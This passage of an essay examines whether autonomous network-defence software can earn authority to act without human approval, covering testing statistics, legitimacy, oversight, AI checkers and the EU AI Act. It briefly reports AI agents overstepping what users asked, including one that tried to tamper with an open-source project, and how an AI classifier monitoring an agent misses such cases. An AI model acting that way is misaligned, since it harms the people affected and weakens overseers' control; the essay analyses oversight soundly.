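Software that misses almost every attack could have the same headline figures as software that catches almost all of them, so an operator should ask separately for the share of attacks missed.

Shadow mode is worst at measuring missed attacks. A false alarm leaves an entry that a reviewer can check. If the software misses an attack and nobody else notices it, its decision to let the traffic through looks correct in the log. Drug trials have a similar problem. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. A network operator can stage its own attacks in shadow mode and count how many the software flags, but this tests only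 attacks the operator can think of.

Another weakness is that the software never blocks anything during the rehearsal. Suppose one machine floods a server for an hour and the software logs thousands of correct decisions to block it. In real use the first block would have ended the flood, so those thousands of decisions amount to roughly one test. Real blocks can also cause trouble that the log doesn't show, such as a payment program crashing when it loses its connection. A short live trial on a few unimportant machines would help with both problems.

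Even so, a complete log is better evidence than vendors usually offer. Darktrace describes a suspected malware infection at a customer that required human confirmation, and lists what its product would have blocked in fully autonomous mode. As with the ransomware case Heinemeyer described, the vendor chose the example after it knew what had happened. Morley's log would include every decision, each made by the software before anyone knew the outcome.

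It also matters who writes up the results. Morley wants to separate the people who build the system from those who grant it authority. But in the pilots that NullRabbit's *IBSR* describes, customers upload their traffic data and the company sends back a finished report, with "no analysis required on your end". Customers could check the report because the code is open source, but those who signed up to avoid doing the analysis probably won't.

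Morley reports one live test, in which a single source sent more than 2,400 connection requests a second. This was a SYN flood, an attack that ties up a server with connections the attacker never completes. Blocking would have removed 89 per cent of the attack traffic, but IBSR reported that it was not ready because the upper bound on its false-positive rate was 100 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit. Morley takes this as a sign that the design works. The test does show that the threshold can prevent a block, but it provides no evidence about how often the software would block legitimate traffic, because an upper bound of 100 per cent does not rule out any rate.

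### How long a rehearsal needs to be

A simple rule shows how much a clean record proves. If the software makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This is the rule of three. It comes from finding the error rate *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

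To meet the 5 per cent limit in Morley's test, the software would need about 60 harmless cases without a false alarm. To show a rate below 0.02 per cent, it would need 15,000. The network in the earlier example could tolerate only one false alarm in ten million if 99 per cent of its blocks were to be right. Showing that would take 30 million harmless connections, or three days of its traffic. Self-driving cars are much harder to test in this way. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of such systems, notes that demonstrating safety by mileage alone is impractical when the accidents are rare and catastrophic.

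Attacks are much scarcer than harmless connections, and dividing them into classes leaves even fewer in each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients, and it works the same way for classes of attack. If the software missed none of 3,000 attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.1 per cent. If those attacks were spread evenly over 30 classes, the limit for each class would be 3 per cent.

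The trials also have to be independent, and thousands of decisions about one flood are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that wrongly assuming independence can make an assessor far too confident. In its more cautious calculations, confidence rose more slowly as failure-free tests accumulated, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. Confidence can fall in this way because a very long run without failures may mean that the tests were all alike.

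The rule fails altogether when the next case comes from a different distribution than the one the trials sampled. Suppose the retailer rehearses its software throughout September without a single false alarm. In November it advertises a sale, and thousands of new customers arrive within a minute, much as traffic would in a flood attack. The September record sets no upper limit on how many of them the software would block, or on how often it would miss attacks through a flaw that nobody was exploiting in September. An opponent can also choose the next attack, and will prefer one that the software gets wrong.

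### From past traffic to new attacks

Several studies have tested detectors on traffic unlike their training data. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was trained and tested separately on two public traffic recordings, and reached 95 per cent accuracy on one and 99.8 per cent on the other. Its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on one recording and tested on the other.

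*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated the exercise with recordings from 2017 and 2018 in which the attackers used largely the same tools. A random forest trained on the 2017 traffic caught 68 per cent of the attacks in 2018. One trained on the 2018 traffic caught 40 per cent of the attacks in 2017, and only 54 per cent of its alarms were right. According to *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), earlier researchers also found a substantial drop in performance for detectors that learn without labelled attacks.

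These results support Morley against vendors, because they are a good reason to test software on the network it will defend. But networks change over time. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested models on traffic from a later period. Most still tended to score attacks higher than harmless traffic, but with their old thresholds they caught only 8 per cent of attacks. No model caught any attacks from a family missing from the training data. A common summary score nevertheless stayed above 0.998 out of 1, because one kind of traffic made up nearly the whole test, so a company that watched only that score would have thought its software almost perfect.

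Morley's framework does provide for changing performance, since the software loses its authority when its results get worse, but this helps only after a new attack has got through and somebody has noticed. A better way to support the third premise is to use the record for smaller predictions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft, which might make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime but only about 1,000 before certification. Those test flights can't show that the aircraft will be safe for decades, but they can help to justify flying a small fleet for six months, and the record from those months then helps to justify the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving cars, called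 confidence bootstrapping.

The retailer could likewise let its software isolate 20 laptops for a month and then extend the permission to 200. This would sensibly limit the harm from false blocks. But the aircraft argument also relies on the aircraft's software probably having no faults, based on evidence of how engineers built it. Nobody can believe that of a detector with a known false-alarm rate. A quiet first month is also weak evidence of how the detector will handle a new kind of attack, which may not arrive until the third year.

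The premise is more plausible for new attacks that soon turn into familiar behaviour. Jibunoh and colleagues expect this of most attacks through undisclosed flaws.

### Heartbleed before anyone had named it

Morley illustrates the framework with Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 in widely used encryption software. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message, which the other sends back to show the connection still works. The flaw let an attacker send a tiny message and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory in return, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

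In Morley's scenario, which he describes as illustrative, IBSR is monitoring a group of payment servers before the flaw is public. During the rehearsal, it flagged unusual TLS behaviour 23 times. Reviewers confirmed 19 of these as malicious, and the other four were legitimate clients running old software. IBSR has learned that heartbeat replies are about as long as the requests. Then dozens of addresses begin sending requests of a few bytes and receiving 64 kilobytes each time. IBSR classifies this as abuse with 91.3 per cent confidence. This is above the operator's 90 per cent threshold for TLS anomalies, so Guard blocks the requests.

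Guard should probably have done nothing under the framework's rules. Nineteen out of 23 is 83 per cent, which is below the threshold, and Morley allows no exceptions. The sample is also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 63 to 93 per cent. The operator would need 29 correct flags in a row, or 89 flags with no more than four mistakes, to be 95 per cent confident that at least nine flags in ten are right.

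Morley may have meant the threshold to apply to the 91.3 per cent, which is the model's estimate for a single event, rather than the 83 per cent, which is how often its earlier flags were right. That estimate is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 91 per cent of the flags it makes with that confidence are correct. The scenario includes no check of the model's calibration, and the software would not need a rehearsal if high stated confidence were enough.

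The details make the scenario less convincing as a test of unknown threats. The 19 confirmed cases were other kinds of abuse, such as malformed messages sent to find faults. The operator had also decided in advance to limit heartbeat blocking to addresses that repeatedly showed the mismatch, so somebody must already have thought of this kind of abuse. Waiting for a repeat would let every address take some of the server's memory before being blocked. The released version of IBSR could not have detected the mismatch, because it doesn't inspect packet contents.

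Blocking might still have been the right decision. Legitimate heartbeats are rare, so a false block would do far less harm than the theft of encryption keys, and even a 63 per cent chance that the threat was real would more than justify it.

### Attacks outside every class

If an attack falls outside every class the operator has tested, a person still has to approve the response. Playbooks have the same limitation, which earned autonomy was supposed to fix.

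Morley could reply that the classes can describe anomalies rather than attacks, as "TLS protocol anomalies" does in the Heartbleed scenario, so an attack can fall within a class before anyone has discovered it. This solves the problem of coverage, but the record for such a class is an average over cases that may have little in common. If the software correctly flagged 90 malformed messages and wrongly flagged ten odd heartbeats, its record on TLS anomalies would be 90 per cent even though it was wrong about every heartbeat it flagged.

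Morley himself warns against "scope creep" and says that extending authority requires new evidence, not extrapolation. Using a record on malformed messages to authorise blocks on heartbeats is extrapolation, even if both belong to one class. A narrower class makes the evidence more relevant but leaves more new attacks outside it. Any choice of classes still requires extrapolation to cover new attacks, because a rehearsal can't include an attack that nobody has yet made.

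A rehearsal can still help against unknown attacks if the operator uses it to answer the easier question of how often the software will isolate machines by mistake. It can show, for instance, that the software would have wrongly isolated fewer than two office laptops a week. That figure doesn't depend on what the next attack looks like, though it does depend on office routines staying much the same. With that figure, a cap and a time limit, the operator can roughly estimate how much disruption to expect from letting the software act on any strange behaviour. The operator still does not know whether the software will recognise a new attack, which is what Morley hoped to establish.

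### Whether reliability gives a right to act

Even a perfect record would not establish the fourth premise. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people who know best are therefore entitled to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the point to AI systems far more capable than any network defence, but it also applies to simpler ones. A security vendor whose software never made a mistake would still have no right to run it on the retailer's network uninvited.

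The best reply is that the retailer already has authority over its own machines and needs only a good reason to delegate some of it, which the software's record can provide. "Earned autonomy" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the authority comes from the operator and the software's performance only helps to justify delegating it. With that correction, the fourth premise is sound for the retailer's own laptops.

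Refusing to delegate isn't necessarily negligent. NullRabbit's *Earned Autonomy* treats the log as a measure of the harm caused by waiting. Suppose the log shows that the shop went offline in 40 floods while staff waited for approval, and that the software would have stopped all of them with a handful of false blocks. The managers would find it hard to defend another year of waiting unless they had found another way to stop the floods, such as hiring a night analyst. But floods are a familiar attack, and a playbook could have stopped them. No software has a proven record against an attack that nobody has seen, so a manager who keeps that decision with a person hasn't ignored any proof.

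### People who never agreed

A retailer can have authority over its own server and still treat the people it cuts off unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that political philosophers use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, power is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if it is actually justified. Even customers' complete trust in a bank's security software would make it legitimate only in the descriptive sense.

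The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out Joseph Raz's influential account of authority in the normative sense, the "normal justification thesis". Under this thesis, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directions than by deciding for yourself. For example, a shopper whose laptop is infected has a good reason not to type in a card number. If the retailer's software can detect the infection and she can't, she does better by accepting the block.

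Raz's view suits earned autonomy well because, as Rost notes, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its record. But Morley's log goes to the operator, so the retailer would have to publish how often the software wrongly blocks people before customers could assess it.

The justification also has to hold for each person separately. In the Heartbleed scenario, all four false flags were on clients running old software. People who use such software might lose their connection repeatedly, so the retailer could have authority over most of its customers but not over them. The case is weaker still for an outsider who shares an internet address with an infected machine and wants to look up the shop's opening hours, because the block protects the shop but does almost nothing for the outsider.

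In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Stephen Darwall objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Even if a financial adviser's clients would do better by always following the advice, Darwall argues, the adviser has no right to demand that they obey. Raz accepts that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Risking one's own savings may be such a matter, but connecting an infected laptop to a shop's server is not, because it endangers other people.

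On other theories, power over people requires their consent. The political philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that people can consent without saying so, but only under strict conditions. Everyone must understand that what they are doing counts as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and it must not be too hard to give or refuse. A shop could meet these conditions with a plain notice that its software may cut off suspicious connections, since customers who object can shop elsewhere. A hospital's patients usually can't go elsewhere so easily, and the outsider with the shared address has not agreed to anything.

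A strict requirement of consent would be absurd, however, because attackers would never give it. Functionalist theories avoid this problem by holding that some ends are urgent enough to justify power without consent. Philosophers developed these theories to explain the authority of states. The same reasoning would plausibly cover a hospital that blocks strangers to keep its wards running, but it gives much less support to a shop protecting its sales figures.

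Other philosophers ask whether those in power use fair procedures and can justify what they do to everyone affected. In *Lecture I*, on the power of algorithms, Seth Lazar (2024) asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to it. Good results answer only the first question. Lazar thinks anyone who governs a community, by setting and enforcing its rules, must get their authority from that community through democratic procedures. He gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions often seem reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

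Lazar makes an exception for people acting within their own proper domain, where it is easy to answer how power should be used and who should use it. A retailer that refuses connections to its own server mostly fits this exception. A company that filters traffic for thousands of websites fits it less well, because it decides who can reach a large part of the web and the people it turns away have little say in its rules. An error-free rehearsal would show that such a company blocks the correct traffic, but not that it has the right to decide. Lazar also allows that a grave emergency can justify unaccountable power, but he expects such emergencies to be rare, whereas filtering software blocks people every day.

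The company could improve its position by explaining itself. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people their decisions affect. A filtering company would then have to publish its rules and error rates, so that even people it has never blocked could object to them. Software like IBSR would make this difficult. Morley concedes that the only explanation for a block may be statistical, and few people could judge from an anomaly score whether the rule behind it was fair.

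## What human oversight can still do

Customers who can't judge an anomaly score depend on someone inside the organisation to check the software. Organisations call this human oversight, a term that covers four jobs. Suppose the retailer's software isolates an office laptop for an hour at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

| Job | What the person does | At machine speed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | decides months earlier that software may isolate laptops | still possible |
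| Approving | agrees to isolate this laptop | too late |
| Interrupting | reconnects the laptop at 2.20 a.m. | possible if the action lasts long enough |
| Reviewing | checks on Monday whether the isolation was right | possible, but prevents only the next mistake |

People cannot approve each action at machine speed, so the human decision has to come earlier. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that a similar change occurs in military command, where human authority moves from the moment of action into design and policy as systems become more autonomous.

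The Five Eyes agencies want people to approve an AI agent's high-impact actions, monitor the agent, interrupt it when necessary and audit it afterwards. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency, released their joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Under the guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and defending a payment server is unlikely to qualify.

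### How well people approve under pressure

When an attack is slow enough for a person to approve the response, the value of that approval depends on how often the person notices that a proposed action is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, are not encouraging. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

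Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts as well as novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training does not prevent this. Ghanem also cites an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Security teams also receive more alerts than they can check. The vendor Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. These are analysts' own estimates, published by a company that sells products to address the problem, but the workload is also heavy in the earlier example, where the network produced about 2,100 alarms a day. Investigating each for ten minutes would take 350 hours, or a full shift for 44 analysts.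 Five analysts could spend a minute on each, but that is rarely long enough to find out whether a laptop is infected.

The clearest recent figures on approving an AI agent's actions come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the actions for which it asked permission. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were sensible, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless. It would be much more useful to know how many of the bad requests users refused.

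Users also seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. In a study published in February, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had partly replaced approval with interruption, which is reasonable for code they can restore from an earlier version.

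### The person who always clicks "approve"

Requiring a person to approve every action gives attackers more time without improving the decisions. The Cipher Brief's opinion article calls this the worst of both options and says it mainly provides someone to hold accountable afterwards. Its example is Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica exposed in 2025. Engineers in China maintained American government cloud systems by having less skilled workers in the United States enter changes for them, often without understanding them.

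Security Management's *The Authority Gap* reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents in the aerospace industry. Its author, a threat manager in that industry, wants people to audit the agents' operating rules instead of individual transactions.

The reply is that a reviewer who seldom refuses anything may still prevent a very expensive mistake. The earlier calculation of when software should act alone can test this. As before, *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of a false block and *L* the loss that waiting would allow. Let *d* be the share of wrong blocks that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer never refuses a correct block, asking for approval is better than letting the software act alone when:

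**(1 − p) × d × C > p × L**

For the payment server with an analyst who decides within minutes, *C* was £500,000 and *L* was £50,000. The table shows how accurate the software must be before approval stops being worthwhile.

| Wrong blocks the reviewer refuses | Approval is worthwhile if the share of proposed blocks that are right is below |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| Half | 83% |
| One in ten | 50% |
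| None | approval is never worthwhile |

The reply is therefore correct for the payment server, unless the software is very accurate or the reviewer actually approves everything. It is wrong for the office laptop, where even a perfect reviewer would justify the delay only below the earlier threshold of 0.4 per cent.

Refusals also help to improve the system, a benefit that the formula leaves out. The Cipher Brief concedes that reviewers catch obvious errors and that their corrections have this effect.

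An organisation can estimate *d* by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, as Ghanem suggests. If the retailer plants 20 unjustified isolations and the analyst refuses three, the analyst is probably catching far fewer than half of the wrong ones. Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the software's. An analyst would first see the laptop's unusual connections without the label "94 per cent likely to be ransomware". This takes longer, so it suits decisions about important servers better than a queue of 2,000 alarms.

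For a queue that long, Ghanem expects people to catch more mistakes by thoroughly auditing a sample of actions afterwards than by approving every one. No experiment has tested this on network defence, but a random sample is likely to include a mistake that is repeated often. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each case can audit 48 blocks in an eight-hour shift. If a faulty rule causes a tenth of the day's blocks, a random sample of 48 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one block in 2,100 is wrong, the chance is about 2 per cent, so an audit is a poor substitute for approval when a single mistake would be a disaster.

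### Whether a second AI can approve instead

A second AI can check a proposed block in well under a second and doesn't get tired. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The earlier formula for two detectors expressed this as a covariance. Ghanem also gives it as a "coincident-failure ratio", originally for one AI that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. Applied to blocking, the ratio is:

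**checker's miss rate on the first system's own mistakes ÷ its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source**

A ratio of one means that the two systems fail independently. Suppose 1 per cent of proposed blocks are wrong, and the checker misses 5 per cent of the wrong blocks that testers plant. With a ratio of one, it also misses 5 per cent of the first system's mistakes, so 0.05 per cent of all proposals are wrong and get through. With a ratio of six, it misses 30 per cent of those mistakes, and the share rises to 0.3 per cent. Out of 10,000 proposed blocks, 30 wrong ones get through instead of five.

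The figure of six is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured ratio for network defence. Studies of AI-written code suggest the real figure would be above one. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program from one specification. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study Ghanem cites, Nogueira and colleagues combined five versions by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given.

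Buying the checker from another vendor may not help as much as a customer expects, because vendors train their models on much of the same public data. Ghanem also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. A retailer should therefore measure the ratio for the two products it uses, and again whenever either vendor changes its model.

Anthropic has tried the idea in Claude Code's "auto mode", introduced in March 2026, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17 per cent is imprecise because there were so few cases, but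 a checker like this would clearly be better than a person who approves everything.

Two AI systems that read the same falsified log can make the same mistake even if their designs have nothing in common. A simpler check is often more independent. For example, a short program can look up whether the target is on the forbidden list, or whether IT has scheduled a migration, without interpreting the log. Such a program can prevent some of the most damaging mistakes, although it can't recognise an attack.

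The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance allows several AI agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, but calls for a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. A second AI can take over some of the checking, but someone with the authority to isolate a payment server, for example, still has to decide in advance that agreement between two programs is enough to isolate it.

### Stopping the software

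Britain's NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried and failed to tamper with an open-source project.

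The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's process. The organisation should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying AI model. The NCSC also recommends monitoring higher-risk agents in real time.

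Stopping defence software is more complicated than stopping most agents, because the actions it has already taken stay in force. If an analyst halts the retailer's software after it has isolated five laptops, the laptops remain cut off until somebody reconnects them or the isolation expires. The analyst's account also has to keep working, so the software should not be able to suspend it. Ghanem adds that the stop mechanism should not depend on the AI it controls, since an attacker who has corrupted that AI may have corrupted its internal checks too.

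Halting the software also leaves the network less protected, and an intruder might provoke strange behaviour so that staff switch the software off. Under the Five Eyes guidance, designers should make agents stop and call a person whenever the agents are uncertain. That is sensible for an agent that pays invoices but not for defence against new attacks, which usually produce uncertain alarms. A retailer could instead have the software fall back on its playbooks while someone investigates.

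The NCSC also suggests that organisations test agents during office hours before letting them work at night or at weekends. This is a good way to find mistakes while people are available to correct them. But attackers launch most ransomware outside business hours, so a company that only runs its agents during office hours will have them switched off when it is most likely to need them. Kang and colleagues' override probability measures whether anyone could interrupt the agents at those hours.

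### Air defence as a precedent

Armed forces have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because an incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before its first use in the field. It exempts from these reviews supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target objects and not people. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

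The directive explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it neither authorises nor forbids automated network defence. It is still a useful precedent because it allows a person to supervise a weapon without approving each shot. That permission resembles an action envelope because it depends on what the system protects, what it may target and how fast the attack is.

The Patriot missile system shows how human supervision can fail. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false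 alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles. The system had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. But the board found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, and it recommended giving operators more control. With about 41,000 coalition flights and up to 60 Patriot units, friendly aircraft may have come into the system's view millions of times, so even a very low error rate could be deadly. Similarly, a company that screens ten million connections a day could make many mistakes even with a very low error rate.

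Experience in air defence supports setting rules in advance when there is no time for approval, but it gives little reason to expect much from hurried approval. The Tornado's misclassification is also relevant to unknown threats, because software can place something unfamiliar in a familiar category with high confidence and act on it. The case for letting software act alone is still stronger in an office network than in air defence, because an analyst can reconnect a laptop, whereas a missile strike on an aircraft can't be undone.

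### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, although two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For other high-risk systems, rules set in advance, monitoring and a working stop button could be enough.

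Most automated network defence probably falls outside the high-risk class. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The retailer does not need this exclusion, because its laptops are not critical infrastructure.

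Software that can isolate an electricity substation is a harder case. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example of a cyber-security system for electricity grids that is not classed as high-risk. But that system only monitors traffic and alerts staff, and it is separate from the equipment that controls the grid. The example doesn't settle whether software that can act on that equipment would be high-risk.

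A recent amendment makes it more likely that such software is covered. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble to the same law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to reduce risks to health and safety. A vendor could therefore describe its product as purely for cyber security and rely on recital 55. The grid operator's customers could reply that a wrong isolation might cut power to a hospital, whatever the vendor intended. I find the customers' reading more persuasive, because a recital helps courts to interpret an article but can't override it.

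The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the obligations. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* says they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a grid operator that lets software isolate a substation has no duty under Article 14 to make sure someone can stop the software, though national cyber-security law may already require something similar.

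## Who answers for a wrong action that nobody approved

Suppose the grid operator's software isolates a substation by mistake and leaves a street of shops without power for a morning. The shopkeepers might want someone to blame, money for their lost sales, an account of what happened, and their power back. The conditions for meeting each of these demands are different, although people often call them all accountability.

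| | What it means | Does it need a person who decided at the moment of action? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | someone behaved badly or carelessly | no, an earlier careless choice is enough |
| Legal liability | a court can order someone to pay, or punish them | usually not |
| Duty to explain | someone must find out what happened and tell those affected | no, but it needs records |
| Duty to repair | someone must put things right as far as possible, even if no court would order it | no |

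The main legal exceptions are fraud and most serious crimes, which require a guilty state of mind. Nobody is morally to blame either if everyone made sensible choices beforehand. The operator would still owe the shopkeepers an explanation and a working supply, because it controls the network and exposed them to the risk by automating the response.

### Four assumptions and a substation

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that most rules for cyber security and AI depend on four assumptions, and that machine-speed defence breaks all four. Their substation example is a good test. Suppose the commands that made the software isolate part of the control network really came from an engineer running a test.

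One assumption is that an identifiable person makes each decision. If a regulator asks who isolated the network, the answer will be that nobody did so at that moment, and the authors conclude that responsibility is spread among designers, operators, vendors and owners. But the utility can still name the person who approved the list of permitted actions, and under the authors' own design, operators must be able to trace every action to an authorised policy. The authors also overstate their case when they write that NIST's framework for managing AI risk assumes a traceable decision-maker at the time of action. Under that framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, and they can make those decisions months before the system acts.

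Escalation is also a human procedure, in which staff warn the people concerned before doing anything serious. This fails in the example, because a neighbouring utility could lose its data link before anyone picks up a telephone. But it failed on power grids long ago too. Protection relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second without a call to anyone, and engineers investigate afterwards. People can also still take over after the first few milliseconds, which is the purpose of the proposed escalation thresholds.

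The authors also think that existing rules expect transparency during the decision. Nobody can follow the software's reasoning in milliseconds, so investigators have to reconstruct it from logs, measurements and the state of the model, much as air accident investigators have worked from flight recorders for decades. The OECD's AI principles, which the authors cite as assuming live oversight, also provide for people to challenge a result that harmed them, which they can only do afterwards. The practical danger is that the records are missing or an intruder has altered them.

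The remaining assumption, that responsibility stays within borders, may not hold. Isolating the substation might disturb a utility in the next country, and the paper describes a grey zone between the responsibility of states and the liability of companies. Cross-border failures also have precedents. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio spread as relays tripped automatically, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the cause largely to an Ohio utility that had let trees grow too close to its lines and whose staff did not know that their alarm system had stopped working. Private claims can also cross borders, and EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. Getting evidence from an unwilling company abroad is harder.

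The authors conclude that "core governance expectations no longer hold". Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that people must meet those expectations before and after the action instead of during it. The authors acknowledge that systems that choose their own responses without human approval are still largely conceptual or at an early stage.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

Philosophers have discussed a deeper version of the problem since Andreas Matthias published *The responsibility gap* in 2004. Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But neither can predict how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after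 it leaves the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

An anomaly detector fits this description fairly well. It learns from one network's traffic, which its maker has never seen. Nobody could have predicted that it would mistake this particular engineer's test for an attack.

The most common reply is that a person can be responsible for a kind of error without predicting the particular one. Someone who keeps an aggressive dog doesn't know which visitor it will bite. Likewise, a security chief who chooses to use software after reading that it wrongly isolates two machines a week knows that it will wrongly isolate more. I think this reply succeeds for most false blocks, because they are the best-documented errors these systems make. It is weaker when the kind of error is new, for example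 if two companies' defences each misclassify the other's responses as attacks and keep escalating.

If the security chief weighed the risk sensibly, being responsible for the choice doesn't make them blameworthy for the result. Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that this leaves a responsibility gap, since people have always suffered accidents that were nobody's fault. John Danaher points out that people who have been hurt tend to want someone to punish, and calls the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap".

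They may then punish the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it by putting the blame on the nearest person. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

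In network defence, the person nearest to a wrong automated action is usually the analyst on shift. An organisation that asks one analyst to supervise 2,000 alarms a day, and then disciplines that analyst for missing a bad one, has created a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

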